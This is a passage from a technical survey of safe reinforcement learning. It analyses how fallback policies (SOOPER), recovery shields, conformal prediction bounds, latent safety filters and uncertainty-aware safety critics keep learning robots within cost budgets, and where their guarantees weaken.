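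This test is very strict. With runs of 100 steps, noise of 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, a spare budget of 5 allows the actions to differ by only about 0.00005 at each step. As and colleagues acknowledge that such expansion is generally difficult to evaluate in continuous spaces.

For a fixed number of runs, ActSafe chooses safe policies that visit the most uncertain states, and only afterwards maximises reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every run's expected cost stays within the budget. The number of runs needed to guarantee a nearly optimal policy grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the run length $T$, so doubling $T$ requires at least 64 times as many runs.

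### SOOPER and its set of plausible models

SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), requires only one safe policy and determines during a run when to use it. A designer can train this fallback policy cautiously in an inaccurate simulator or from recorded data. The fallback may earn little reward, but it must stay within the budget under every model considered plausible before learning begins.

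After each run, the agent updates the mean and uncertainty of its model. The set of plausible models $\mathcal F_n$ contains every function that has stayed inside the confidence region through every update. New data can therefore remove models from the set but never add any.

For the fallback $\hat\pi$, the pessimistic cost from state $s$ is the highest expected cost under any plausible model:

$$\bar V_c(s) = \max_{\tilde f \in \mathcal F_n} \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi,\tilde f}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big] .$$

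Finding the worst model would mean searching a space of functions, which is intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the fallback with the mean model $\mu_n$ and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of every step:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi,\mu_n}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big] .$$

If the weight $\lambda$ is large enough, $Q_n$ is at least the cost of taking action $a$ and then following the fallback under the worst plausible model. DOPE used a similar penalty in tabular problems. Here the agent can learn $Q_n$ from simulated data with standard critic training methods.

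### When the fallback takes over

Before each action, the agent adds the discounted cost it has already incurred to the pessimistic cost of what comes next. It takes the learned policy's action only if

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d .$$

Otherwise the fallback takes over. Suppose the budget is 10, discounting is negligible and the run has cost 4 so far. The proposed action and the fallback's behaviour afterwards would cost at most 5 on average, so the expected total is at most 9 and the action goes ahead. It costs 1, which brings the run's cost to 5. The next proposed action leads closer to danger and has a pessimistic cost of 5.5, for a total of 10.5, so the fallback takes over. The previous check already showed that handing over at this point would keep the expected total at or below 9.

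The proof repeats this reasoning for every step and assumes that once the fallback takes over, it stays in control for the rest of the run. The rule as stated checks again at every step and would let the learned policy take over again, so a program has to enforce this assumption separately.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost of every run is within the budget. The theorem assumes that:

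- the noise is independent and Gaussian, with a known standard deviation;
- the designer knows the fastest rates at which the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and the norm limit $B$;
- the confidence regions contain the true dynamics with the stated probability;
- the fallback is safe under every initially plausible model, and from any state it costs no more than the best policy within the budget.

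The last condition, about the best policy, mainly affects reward. If the fallback is more dangerous than the best policy in some states, SOOPER can still be safe, but it may find only the best policy among those from which the fallback can take over in time.

If the agent also learns the cost function, it adds the cost model's error range to each predicted cost.

### How large the penalty has to be

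The theorem requires a weight of

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt m)\,\beta}{\sigma_w} ,$$

where $m$ is the number of state dimensions and $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the limit on the kernel.

Each factor covers a worst case. The proof allows the model's prediction to be wrong by up to $(1+\sqrt m)\beta$ times its uncertainty. Noise spreads the next state around the predicted one, so a small prediction error changes the probabilities of the next states by at most the error's size divided by $\sigma_w$. The proof then assumes that this change can alter the cost from the next step onwards by its largest possible amount, $\gamma c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

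With a cost scale of 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, four state dimensions, $\beta = 2$ and noise of 0.1, the weight is

$$\lambda = 99 \times \frac{3 \times 2}{0.1} = 5{,}940 .$$

An uncertainty of 0.001 therefore adds 5.94 to the cost of a step, when the highest real cost of a step is 1. If the uncertainty stays at that level, the penalties add up to 594, but no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. The estimate is then less informative than assuming the worst possible future. It becomes useful only once the uncertainty is well below 0.00017.

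Suppose the budget is 10 and the fallback itself has zero cost. The penalties alone would then fit the budget only if the uncertainty were below about 0.000017. If the error in each dimension shrinks as $0.1/\sqrt N$, reaching that level takes the equivalent of 141 million measurements at every point on the fallback's route. At 60 measurements a second, a robot would need 27 days for a single point. Less noise would not help, because it makes the measurements more precise but raises the penalty weight by the same factor.

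With these settings, SOOPER would run the fallback almost all the time. This would be safe, but the agent would hardly improve. The calculation is also optimistic, since a $\beta$ derived from the norm limit and the noise is usually larger than 2.

### Planning in a simulation that ends early

The learned policy trains on runs simulated by the model. Whenever the switching rule would hand control to the fallback, the run ends and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. If the fallback would earn 20 and another route would earn 50 without triggering the fallback, training favours the other route. The agent can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning, without a budget or a Lagrangian penalty in its objective.

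SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states:

$$\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert ,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the simulation that can end early. Part of the bonus encourages the agent to look for more reward. The rest encourages it to collect data that could make more policies pass the safety check, even where it expects little reward. The agent thus expands its safe set while it works on the task, whereas ActSafe does so in a separate phase. The bonus doesn't affect the safety proof, because the same check still applies to every action in the real environment.

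A second theorem bounds SOOPER's regret over $N$ runs at the order of $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much information the data can provide about the dynamics. The bound on average regret per run shrinks towards zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, as it does for very smooth kernels. The hidden constants can be enormous. One of them contains $e^{200}$ when there is one action between −1 and 1 and the fallback's actions vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1.

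The regret theorem also seems to need another condition. For the robot beside the drop with $q = 0.01$, the best policy within a 5% budget takes the short route in about half of its runs. SOOPER checks each action separately, so even with a perfect model it would calculate a risk of 9.6% and always reject the short route, and its regret would grow steadily. The proof averages the remaining budget over the actions the best policy might choose, then applies this average to each of them. This step is valid if every one of those actions passes the check, but not if the policy relies on mixing safe actions with risky ones.

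### What an ensemble gives up

The practical version of SOOPER replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and uses the disagreement between their predictions as $\sigma_n$. One reason is that an exact Gaussian process scales poorly with the amount of data, because it has to store a matrix with one row and one column per measurement. For the two million steps recorded in one SOOPER experiment, that matrix would have four trillion entries and take up 32 terabytes.

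A theorem relates a Gaussian process's uncertainty to its true error, but no similar result exists for the disagreement within an ensemble. As with ensembles of cost critics, the networks can share an error. They can also make similar predictions where there is no data, whereas a Gaussian process with a local kernel would return to its prior uncertainty there.

The safety proof also requires that the set of plausible models never expand, so that a fallback that was safe at the start remains safe. Retraining an ensemble can increase its standard deviation and so expand a region based on it. Recalibrating the standard deviation on held-out data can correct its typical size, but the theorem requires the region to contain the true dynamics for all states and actions at once.

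Wendl and colleagues give no value for the penalty weight in their description of the experiments, but they varied it in a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright. With larger weights, the agent stayed within its budget more consistently and lost little performance. With smaller weights, it earned more reward. This suggests they treated the weight as a setting to tune. A weight of 10, for example, would match the formula above only with $\beta = 0.0034$, which would require the model's error to be below 0.34% of its stated uncertainty.

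A smaller weight can still be high enough in practice, because a small prediction error rarely causes the largest possible future cost. The switching argument still works if $Q_n$ is at least the fallback's true cost wherever the agent uses it, but the theorem no longer gives a probability that this condition holds. When SOOPER uses a tuned weight and an ensemble, the evidence for its safety comes from experiments.

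### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The main comparison used five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a pole on a cart and a race car. The fallback was trained in a simulator whose physics differed from the test environment's. For example, the pole simulator varied the pole's length and the motor's strength, and the car simulator ignored the forces between tyres and ground, which the test environment included.

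Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with two standard methods for constrained problems and with SAILR, an earlier method that also ends simulated runs when a backup policy takes over. All the methods started from the same policy. The researchers estimated costs by averaging over 128 runs and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training in all five tasks. Among the methods that stayed within budget, it earned the most reward or about as much as the best.

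Further tests changed one part of the problem at a time:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent sees three grey images of 64 × 64 pixels | Within budget, nearly optimal reward |
| The fallback comes from two million recorded steps | Within budget, more reward than the other methods |
| Random errors of up to 0.25 in actions that range from −1 to 1 | Within budget, no drop in reward |
| Three fallbacks with different levels of caution | Within budget and close to optimal with all three |

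In the test with random errors, the noise was neither Gaussian nor simply added to the next state, so the theorem did not apply as stated. The fallbacks had been trained without this noise, but they were conservative enough to stay safe.

A good fallback also helped the agent learn. In one task, the researchers halved the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15, making it harder to find. Agents that learned from scratch did not solve the task within 200 runs, even with a safe policy to fall back on. An agent that started from the old task's policy and used simple braking as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. In other tests, SOOPER relied on the fallback less and less during training. Without the early endings in simulation, costs remained high in both the pole and car tasks.

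In a hardware experiment, a remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Its fallback came from a physics simulator. After training, SOOPER's reward was roughly twice the fallback's, and its measured costs stayed within the budget throughout learning. The researchers report the mean and standard error over five random seeds. They repeated the experiment with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, and SOOPER again achieved higher reward while keeping costs within the budget.

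This is better evidence than simulation alone, since delays in the car's controls and position measurements made its movements harder to predict. However, the reported costs are averages. In the car task, the cost of a collision increases with the car's speed and is small for a light touch, so the car may have hit tyres even if its average cost was within the budget.

### Recovery within a fixed number of steps

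For some systems, a single violation is unacceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) bounds the probability that a run ever leaves the safe region. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves under this controller.

Before each action, the shield uses a Gaussian process to predict the state after the action and the states that would follow if the backup controller then took over for $N$ steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid around the expected state, and its size reflects both noise and lack of data. The shield accepts the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

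This lets the learner leave the invariant set as long as it can get back. Unlike the fallback in SOOPER's proof, the backup controller can return control to the learner during the same run.

If each check is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, the probability of a violation during the run is at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. With $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$ and 200 steps, the run is safe with probability at least 98%. The paper states this bound for balancing a pole, but lists a tolerance of 0.00001, which would take 2,000 steps to add up to 2%. The maximum return in that task suggests that a run lasts only 200 steps.

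The ellipsoids are also too small for the stated tolerance. Their radius is the number of standard deviations that a single normal variable exceeds with probability $\epsilon_t$, about 3.72 for $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of this size contains 99.2% of the probability, not 99.99%. If the safe region has flat sides, the tolerance applies to crossing one side at one predicted step. With eight sides and 20 steps, the union bound for a single check is 1.6%. The real risk may be much lower, because these crossings overlap and most predictions stay far from most sides, but the stated bound does not follow from this formula alone.

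The safety theorem requires that the Gaussian process is already well calibrated. It also assumes that future states are normally distributed, although non-linear movement can distort their distribution. Goodall found that the distribution was roughly normal in most of the test environments. The implementation fits the kernel's settings to the data and uses a faster approximation to the Gaussian process, so it also departs from the conditions behind the usual confidence regions.

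The shield was tested on ten tasks, with five independent runs of each. At the end of training, the measured probability of safety was 1.000 in every task. In seven of them, the shielded agent had the highest or joint highest reward among the methods that were always safe. Some of those methods had the advantage of knowing the exact dynamics and facing no noise. Early in training, however, the shielded agent committed some violations while its Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated.

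The amount of reward lost to safety varied by task. In a version of the pole task that rewarded movement at a target speed, the shielded agent scored 30.7, while CPO scored 152 but was safe only 98% of the time. In the hardest task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action and the robot collected the reward for staying upright. That controller was designed from a linear approximation to the simulator's dynamics, which a designer would not have if the system were truly unknown.

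### Different guarantees for different kinds of failure

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | Recovery shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it restricts the learner | Before a run, by choosing a safe policy | During a run, when past and pessimistic future costs reach the budget | At any step from which recovery is too uncertain |
| What the designer supplies | A set of safe policies | One safe fallback | A backup controller and its invariant set |
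| What the theorem bounds | Expected cost of each run | Expected discounted cost of each run | Probability of ever leaving the safe region |
| What the tests found | Significantly fewer violations on standard benchmarks | Average costs within budget, including on a real car | No violations at the end of training, but some early on |

If the only cost is a single fatal failure, expected cost is roughly the probability of failing, so the choice between these guarantees depends mainly on what the designer can supply. The guarantees differ more when costs build up gradually. SOOPER could let the race car brush against a tyre if its budget allowed, whereas a recovery shield that treated the tyre as an obstacle would try to prevent any contact.

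## Conformal prediction as an error bound

A Gaussian process gives valid error bounds only if the designer knows how irregular the dynamics can be. Conformal prediction does not need this knowledge. It measures any predictive model's errors on held-out data and uses them to bound the next error. The guarantee depends on new situations resembling those in which the errors were measured, but a learning agent keeps changing the situations it encounters.

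### From past errors to a bound

Suppose a neural network predicts where the robot will be after its next step beside the drop. The designer sets aside 99 recorded steps, compares the network's predictions with the robot's actual positions, and sorts the 99 errors by size. For a miss rate of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 4 cm, the shield draws a circle with that radius around each new prediction and allows the action only if the whole circle lies on the path.

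This works because the new error and the 99 old ones make 100 errors, and if nothing sets the new one apart, it is equally likely to have any rank among them. It exceeds the bound only if it is one of the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. With $N$ calibration errors and a miss rate of $\alpha$, the bound is the $k$th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

This is called split conformal prediction because it uses separate data for training and calibration. If $k$ is larger than $N$, the bound is infinite and the shield blocks every action it checks. At a miss rate of 5%, this happens with fewer than 19 errors, so the method starts out as conservative as possible.

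According to *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026), the guarantee does not require the model to be correct. A poor model has larger errors, so its bound is wider.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a designer has only one. With 99 errors, there is about a 5% chance that the true miss rate is above 9%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, the designer can use the largest of 59 errors as the bound. This works because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05, which is also why the robot needed 59 safe crossings.

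The guarantee is also an average over situations, a property that *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls marginal coverage. If the path is icy on 5% of days, the bound could fail on every icy day and never on a dry one, and the miss rate would still be 5%.

### Bounding a whole run

A shield usually has to be right at every step of a run. For a total miss rate of 5% over 100 steps, the union bound allows each step a miss rate of 0.05%. The formula then needs at least 1,999 calibration errors to give a finite bound. With exactly 1,999, the bound is the largest error, so one unusual error can determine it. If errors tend to grow during a run, each step needs calibration errors from the same point in other runs, which means recording 1,999 runs.

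*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each run a single score, its largest error at any step. The 95th smallest score from 99 runs then bounds every error in a new run with a probability of 95%, and 19 runs are enough for a finite bound. Errors within a run may depend on each other, because only whole runs have to be comparable. But the bound at every step has to be wide enough for the worst step.

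### When the policy changes the data

The calibration errors and the new error must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the steps of a reinforcement learner generally are not, because each state depends on the one before and the policy changes during training.

Suppose the model is wrong by 1 cm on flat ground and by 5 cm beside the drop. During calibration, a cautious policy spends 2% of its steps beside the drop, so the bound for an allowed miss rate of 5% is 1 cm. Because this bound is so narrow, the shield lets the learner use the path beside the drop more often. If the learner spends 30% of its steps on that path, the actual miss rate is 30%, and all the misses happen beside the drop.

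The shield can also have the opposite effect. A wide bound keeps the robot on flat ground, where errors are small. If the designer recalibrates on data collected there, the bound becomes narrow and the shield lets the robot return to the drop.

Other people's reactions add to the problem. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider a car that plans around a pedestrian. The car keeps a distance based on how far pedestrians have strayed from their predicted paths. But if the car drives faster or closer, the pedestrian behaves differently, and those past prediction errors no longer apply.

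They start with a radius large enough to be safe under the initial policy, such as 2 metres. The car drives with this policy several times, and the designer calculates a new radius $q$ from the recorded errors. Before changing the policy, the designer adds an allowance for how much the change could affect the pedestrian:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta_T\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert .$$

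Here $\beta_T$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the car's controls. If $q$ is 0.6 metres, $\beta_T$ is 2 and the controls change by 0.1, the new radius is 0.8 metres. The radius can thus shrink from its cautious starting value even if the pedestrian reacts to the car. However, $\beta_T$ depends on how strongly pedestrians can react, which the designer has to know in advance. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of allowance for other controllers.

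Another approach is to reweight old errors to match the new policy. If the new policy takes an action ten times as often as the old one, errors recorded after that action count ten times as much. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses such weights and starts from a policy known to be safe. The ratios multiply over a long run. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to take each of 20 actions, a run with all 20 gets a weight of about 3,300, and a few such runs can determine the bound. *Conformal Policy Control* acknowledges that these ratios are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly in high-dimensional problems. Its guarantee is also an average, so a particular policy can still exceed the limit if the risk varies a lot, as *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out.

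### Adjusting the bound after each miss

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't try to predict how the data will change. After each step, it checks whether the error exceeded the bound and adjusts the miss rate used to calculate the next one:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t) ,$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next bound. With a target of 5%, one miss has as much effect as 19 steps without one, so the long-run miss rate settles at 5%.

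Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, state the guarantee for a finite number of steps $T$. Whatever the data, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\} + \lambda}{T\lambda} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the miss rate can exceed $\alpha$ by up to 9.6 percentage points over the first 1,000 steps, reaching 14.6%, and by up to about 1 point over the first 10,000.

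The guarantee holds without exchangeability, but it does not bound the risk at a given step. A method with useless bounds, infinite on 19 of every 20 steps and zero on the other, would also have a long-run miss rate of about 5%.

The correction also comes too late to prevent a fatal error, because the bound widens only after a miss. Starting from $\alpha_t = 0.05$ with the same step size, the bound becomes infinite only after six misses in a row. A miss does not always cause an accident, since the robot may have room to spare. But next to an obstacle or a drop, a single miss may cause one before the bound has widened.

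### A shield for hidden changes in physics

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction in a shield for robots whose physics change between episodes. At the start of each episode, the environment draws new values for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction, which the robot cannot observe directly.

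The robot infers their effects from its recent movements. Before training, the researchers fit a small set of neural networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$, called basis functions, to data from many versions of the environment. The model predicts the next state by adding these functions with weights $b_i$:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t) .$$

During an episode, the robot finds the weights that best fit its recent transitions by least squares, which is quick because it only requires inverting a $k \times k$ matrix. The weights summarise the current physics, so they differ between a slippery floor and a rough one. The policy also takes them as input, so it can adapt without retraining.

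The shield needs a bound on how close the robot could get to an obstacle, but conformal prediction gives a bound $\Gamma_t$ on the error in the predicted state. To convert one into the other, Kwon and colleagues assume, as SafeMDP does for terrain, that safety cannot change too abruptly. The safety margin $\nu$ changes by at most $L_\nu$ (its Lipschitz constant) per unit of change in the robot's position or the obstacle's. If both predictions can be wrong by $\Gamma_t$, the margin can be wrong by $2L_\nu\Gamma_t$, so the shield gives each action the score

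$$\nu(\text{predicted}) - 2L_\nu\Gamma_t .$$

If $\nu$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle beyond the required minimum, $L_\nu$ is 1. With $\Gamma_t$ at 5 cm, an action with a predicted margin of 12 cm has a score of 2 cm and passes, while one with a margin of 8 cm fails.

The shield first checks whether the robot is so far from every obstacle that no single action could cause a violation. If so, the policy acts freely. Otherwise, the shield samples several actions from the policy and picks at random among the highest-scoring ones that pass. If none passes, it takes the action with the highest score.

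Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run fraction of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta) ,$$

where $\delta$ is the miss rate and $\bar\epsilon$ is the long-run fraction of steps at which no action passes. With their setting of $\delta = 0.02$, the limit is 2% if a passing action always exists, but 11.8% if there is none on a tenth of the steps. The theorem doesn't bound $\bar\epsilon$. It also assumes that the shield samples enough actions to find a passing one whenever one exists.

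The proof assumes that the error stays below $\Gamma_t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ at every step, which adaptive conformal prediction does not guarantee. However, the theorem limits only the average violation rate. A violation requires either a miss, where the error exceeds $\Gamma_t$, or a step without a passing action, so a long-run miss rate of $\delta$ is enough for the slightly weaker limit $\delta + \bar\epsilon$.

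Applying the bound to a single episode is a bigger problem. The shield collects new calibration data in each episode and runs without the conformal margin for the first 100 steps, when it has the least data on the new physics. Over the remaining 900 steps of a 1,000-step episode, the finite-time formula allows a miss rate of up to 13% with a step size of 0.01.

### What the shield achieved

The main tests used eight simulated tasks, in which a simple robot or a car had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles. Kwon and colleagues trained each agent for two million steps with three random seeds. They also added a term to the training objective to discourage actions with high expected cost. The comparison methods received the true physical parameters, while the shielded agent had to infer them.

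The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation near the end of training. It compares RCPO, a method with an adjustable cost penalty, to agents that combined RCPO with the shield and the extra training term. The ranges cover four versions of the shield, which sampled 5, 10, 20 or 50 actions.

| Task | RCPO alone | With shield and training term |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, goal | 2.50 | 1.96–2.34 |
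| Robot, buttons | 1.69 | 1.58–2.43 |
| Robot, pushing | 0.63 | 0.51–0.90 |
| Robot, circling | 2.47 | 1.38–2.16 |
| Car, goal | 2.23 | 1.84–2.65 |
| Car, buttons | 1.89 | 1.52–1.99 |
| Car, pushing | 0.60 | 0.50–0.86 |
| Car, circling | 1.58 | 1.28–1.88 |

All four versions had fewer violations than RCPO in only two of the eight tasks. In five tasks, RCPO alone already had a violation rate below 2%, the lowest limit the theorem could give. Sampling more actions did not consistently help. Kwon and colleagues attribute this mainly to large prediction errors, which can make the safety scores misleading.

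With PPO-Lagrangian, another penalty method, violations fell most in the robot's circling task, from 13.4% of steps to between 2.0% and 4.3%. However, the training term alone reduced them to 2.2% at the same setting, so it's unclear how much the shield contributed. In the car's goal task, all four shielded versions had slightly more violations than PPO-Lagrangian alone.

The results were more favourable when the physics lay outside the training range. During training, the physics parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values. In the test, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and there were more obstacles. The combination of shield and training term was consistently among the best at balancing reward and safety. It also added only 5% to 45% to the running time, because the full check was needed on fewer than 30% of steps.

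### Calibrated filters for robots with cameras

A robot that relies on cameras may have no explicit list of obstacle positions from which to calculate a margin. It can instead use a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next one. A latent safety filter is a shield that works with these states. It learns a safety value $V$ from imagined runs, using

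$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\} ,$$

where $z$ is the current latent state, $z'$ is the predicted next one and $\ell$ is negative in states that a classifier recognises as failures. $V$ is therefore the lowest margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible. If a proposed action would bring $V$ too low, a fallback policy takes over.

If the world model is wrong, the filter can be dangerously wrong too. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example in which a simulated car drives into an obstacle, though the model's training data include no car entering one. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats unfamiliar predictions as failures too. It measures the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, excluding the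 part due to randomness in the environment, and uses conformal prediction to set the threshold above which a prediction counts as unfamiliar.

They tested it on a real robot arm that had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. They used 30 further runs for calibration. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of the steps stayed below. They then set the threshold at the 28th smallest of these 30 levels.

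They then replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had knocked the tower over, this time letting a filter replace actions. The tower fell in 8% of the runs with UNISafe and in 82% with a filter that ignored the model's uncertainty. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions and the other filter replaced 8%. With only 50 runs, UNISafe's true failure rate could be from about 2% to 19%. The blocks were also in nearly the same arrangement every time.

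In a simulated task with three blocks, the robot failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, 30% with the simpler filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe left 8% of the runs unfinished, compared with 1% for the simpler filter. Seo and colleagues also tested two filters trained with conservative penalties like the one in Conservative Safety Critics. These failed in 33% and 41% of runs. Identifying unfamiliar situations worked better than making the safety estimates pessimistic, at least in this task.

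The conformal guarantee limits only false alarms, so it does not explain these low failure rates. It ensures that in most runs like those in the training data, few steps count as unfamiliar, but it does not ensure that the filter recognises unfamiliar or dangerous steps. Seo and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only this component and that the whole filter has no formal limit on failures.

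Cao and Bansal show how such a filter can fail. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low because all its networks had learned the old speed, and the car crashed. The car also crashed with ACoFi, which Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) present in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. ACoFi adjusts its safety threshold by comparing the learned safety value with its own training target, but the two can match if both come from the same wrong model. In their own tests, Huriot and colleagues found fewer violations with ACoFi than with a fixed threshold, but they describe its guarantee as soft.

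Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one from the next camera image. Adaptive conformal prediction turns these errors into a radius, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the predicted state. The radius starts at its largest permitted value, calibrated on earlier runs, and shrinks if the predictions are accurate. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened and the filter steered the car away in time.

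Their theorem limits the fraction of steps at which the error exceeds the radius, not the probability of a crash. It also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which is not true if only the new run includes a slippery zone. The error can then be larger than any in calibration and exceed even the largest permitted radius. The car avoided the obstacle because it had time to react after the first errors, but a robot already at the edge of a drop would not have that time.

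Neither calibration nor a larger ensemble can make up for a missing ice sensor. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, a filter calibrated to rarely accept a failure rejects both. Such a filter would keep the robot off the path even on dry days.

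## What caution costs in learning and how it is relaxed

A shield that wrongly keeps the robot off a dry path makes each trip twenty steps longer and stops the robot from collecting the data that would correct the mistake. If the shield blocks every action, learning stops altogether. A critic that overestimates danger can hold an agent back even without a shield, because most methods also use the critic to train the policy.

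### High estimates and flat ones

A shield compares the critic's estimate with a threshold, so what matters is how high the estimate is. For training the policy, what matters is how the estimate changes from one action to the next. With a Lagrangian penalty of weight $\lambda$, an agent with continuous actions adjusts its action in the direction

$$\nabla_a Q_R(s,a) - \lambda\,\nabla_a Q_C(s,a) ,$$

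where $Q_R$ is the estimated future reward. If the critic gives all nearby actions the same cost, the second term is zero. The policy then follows the reward alone, even towards the drop, and a larger $\lambda$ makes no difference because it multiplies zero.

A critic that overestimates cost by the same amount everywhere could therefore make a shield block every action and still train the policy correctly. Training goes wrong when the estimates cluster at an upper limit, such as the cap of 1 in Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), or have the wrong slope. Suppose the reward rises by 0.2 for each extra unit of speed on flat ground, where speed is harmless. If the critic estimates that the cost rises by 0.05 per unit, a weight of $\lambda = 10$ turns this error into a penalty of 0.5 per unit, which outweighs the reward, and the robot slows down.

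Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics often have these faults. They compared critics' cost maps with the true one in a task where a simulated car had to reach a goal among 20 hazards. The mean squared error of the slope was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 1.95 for CSC. Yet the agent with CSC earned more reward at a lower cost than the agent with the ordinary critic. This is evidence that CSC distorts the slope, but not that the distortion impairs learning.

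### The Uncertain Safety Critic

The alternative that Bethell and colleagues propose, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), is meant to overstate costs mainly where the critic is uncertain or already predicts a high cost. For each record in a training batch, it computes an uncertainty score

$$u = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i\, g_i^\top + \omega I\Big)^{-1} g .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the critic's estimate for that record with respect to the network's weights, $g_i$ is the gradient for the $i$th record in the batch, and $\omega$ is a tiny constant that ensures the inverse exists. The score is high if training on the other records would barely constrain the estimate.

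The critic's training loss is the usual squared error plus a conservative penalty. The penalty compares the recorded action with actions drawn uniformly at random and is meant to raise the estimates for the random ones. Its weight is proportional to $\log(1+u)$ and doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

CSC instead draws these actions from the current policy, which is why its penalty lowered the estimate for the dangerous action in the earlier two-action example. With uniform draws, the same penalty would have left both estimates unchanged.

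The published formula for USC's penalty is

$$\log \sum_{a'} e^{z(s,a')} - z(s,a) ,$$

where $z$ is the cost estimate after subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Minimising this lowers the estimates for the random actions $a'$ and raises the estimate for the recorded action $a$, so untried actions would look safer. In words, Bethell and colleagues describe the opposite effect, so the sign in the formula is probably a misprint.

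The uncertainty score may also vary less than intended. Each record belongs to the batch that determines its own score, which keeps the score below 1. A batch has 64 records, but a network of the size listed for the experiments has over 65,000 weights. Almost every record can therefore change the weights in some direction that the other 63 do not. With the listed constant of 0.000001, nearly all the scores would be close to 1. Most of the concentration of caution would then come from the doubling, which depends on the predicted cost, not on uncertainty. However, Bethell and colleagues found that the critic's errors rose with the score, so their program may compute the score differently.

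After each update, a refinement step picks the most uncertain records and trains the critic towards an average of their neighbours' costs, giving closer neighbours more weight. If one neighbour is at distance 1 with a cost of 0 and another is at distance 2 with a cost of 0.3, the target is 0.1. A further penalty stops the estimate from moving too far at once.

This works if costs change gradually, but at the edge of the drop, all the robot's recorded neighbours may be on flat ground, which would make the target zero. USC's refinement, unlike SafeMDP, does not account for how quickly safety can change.

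### What the reduction of 40% refers to

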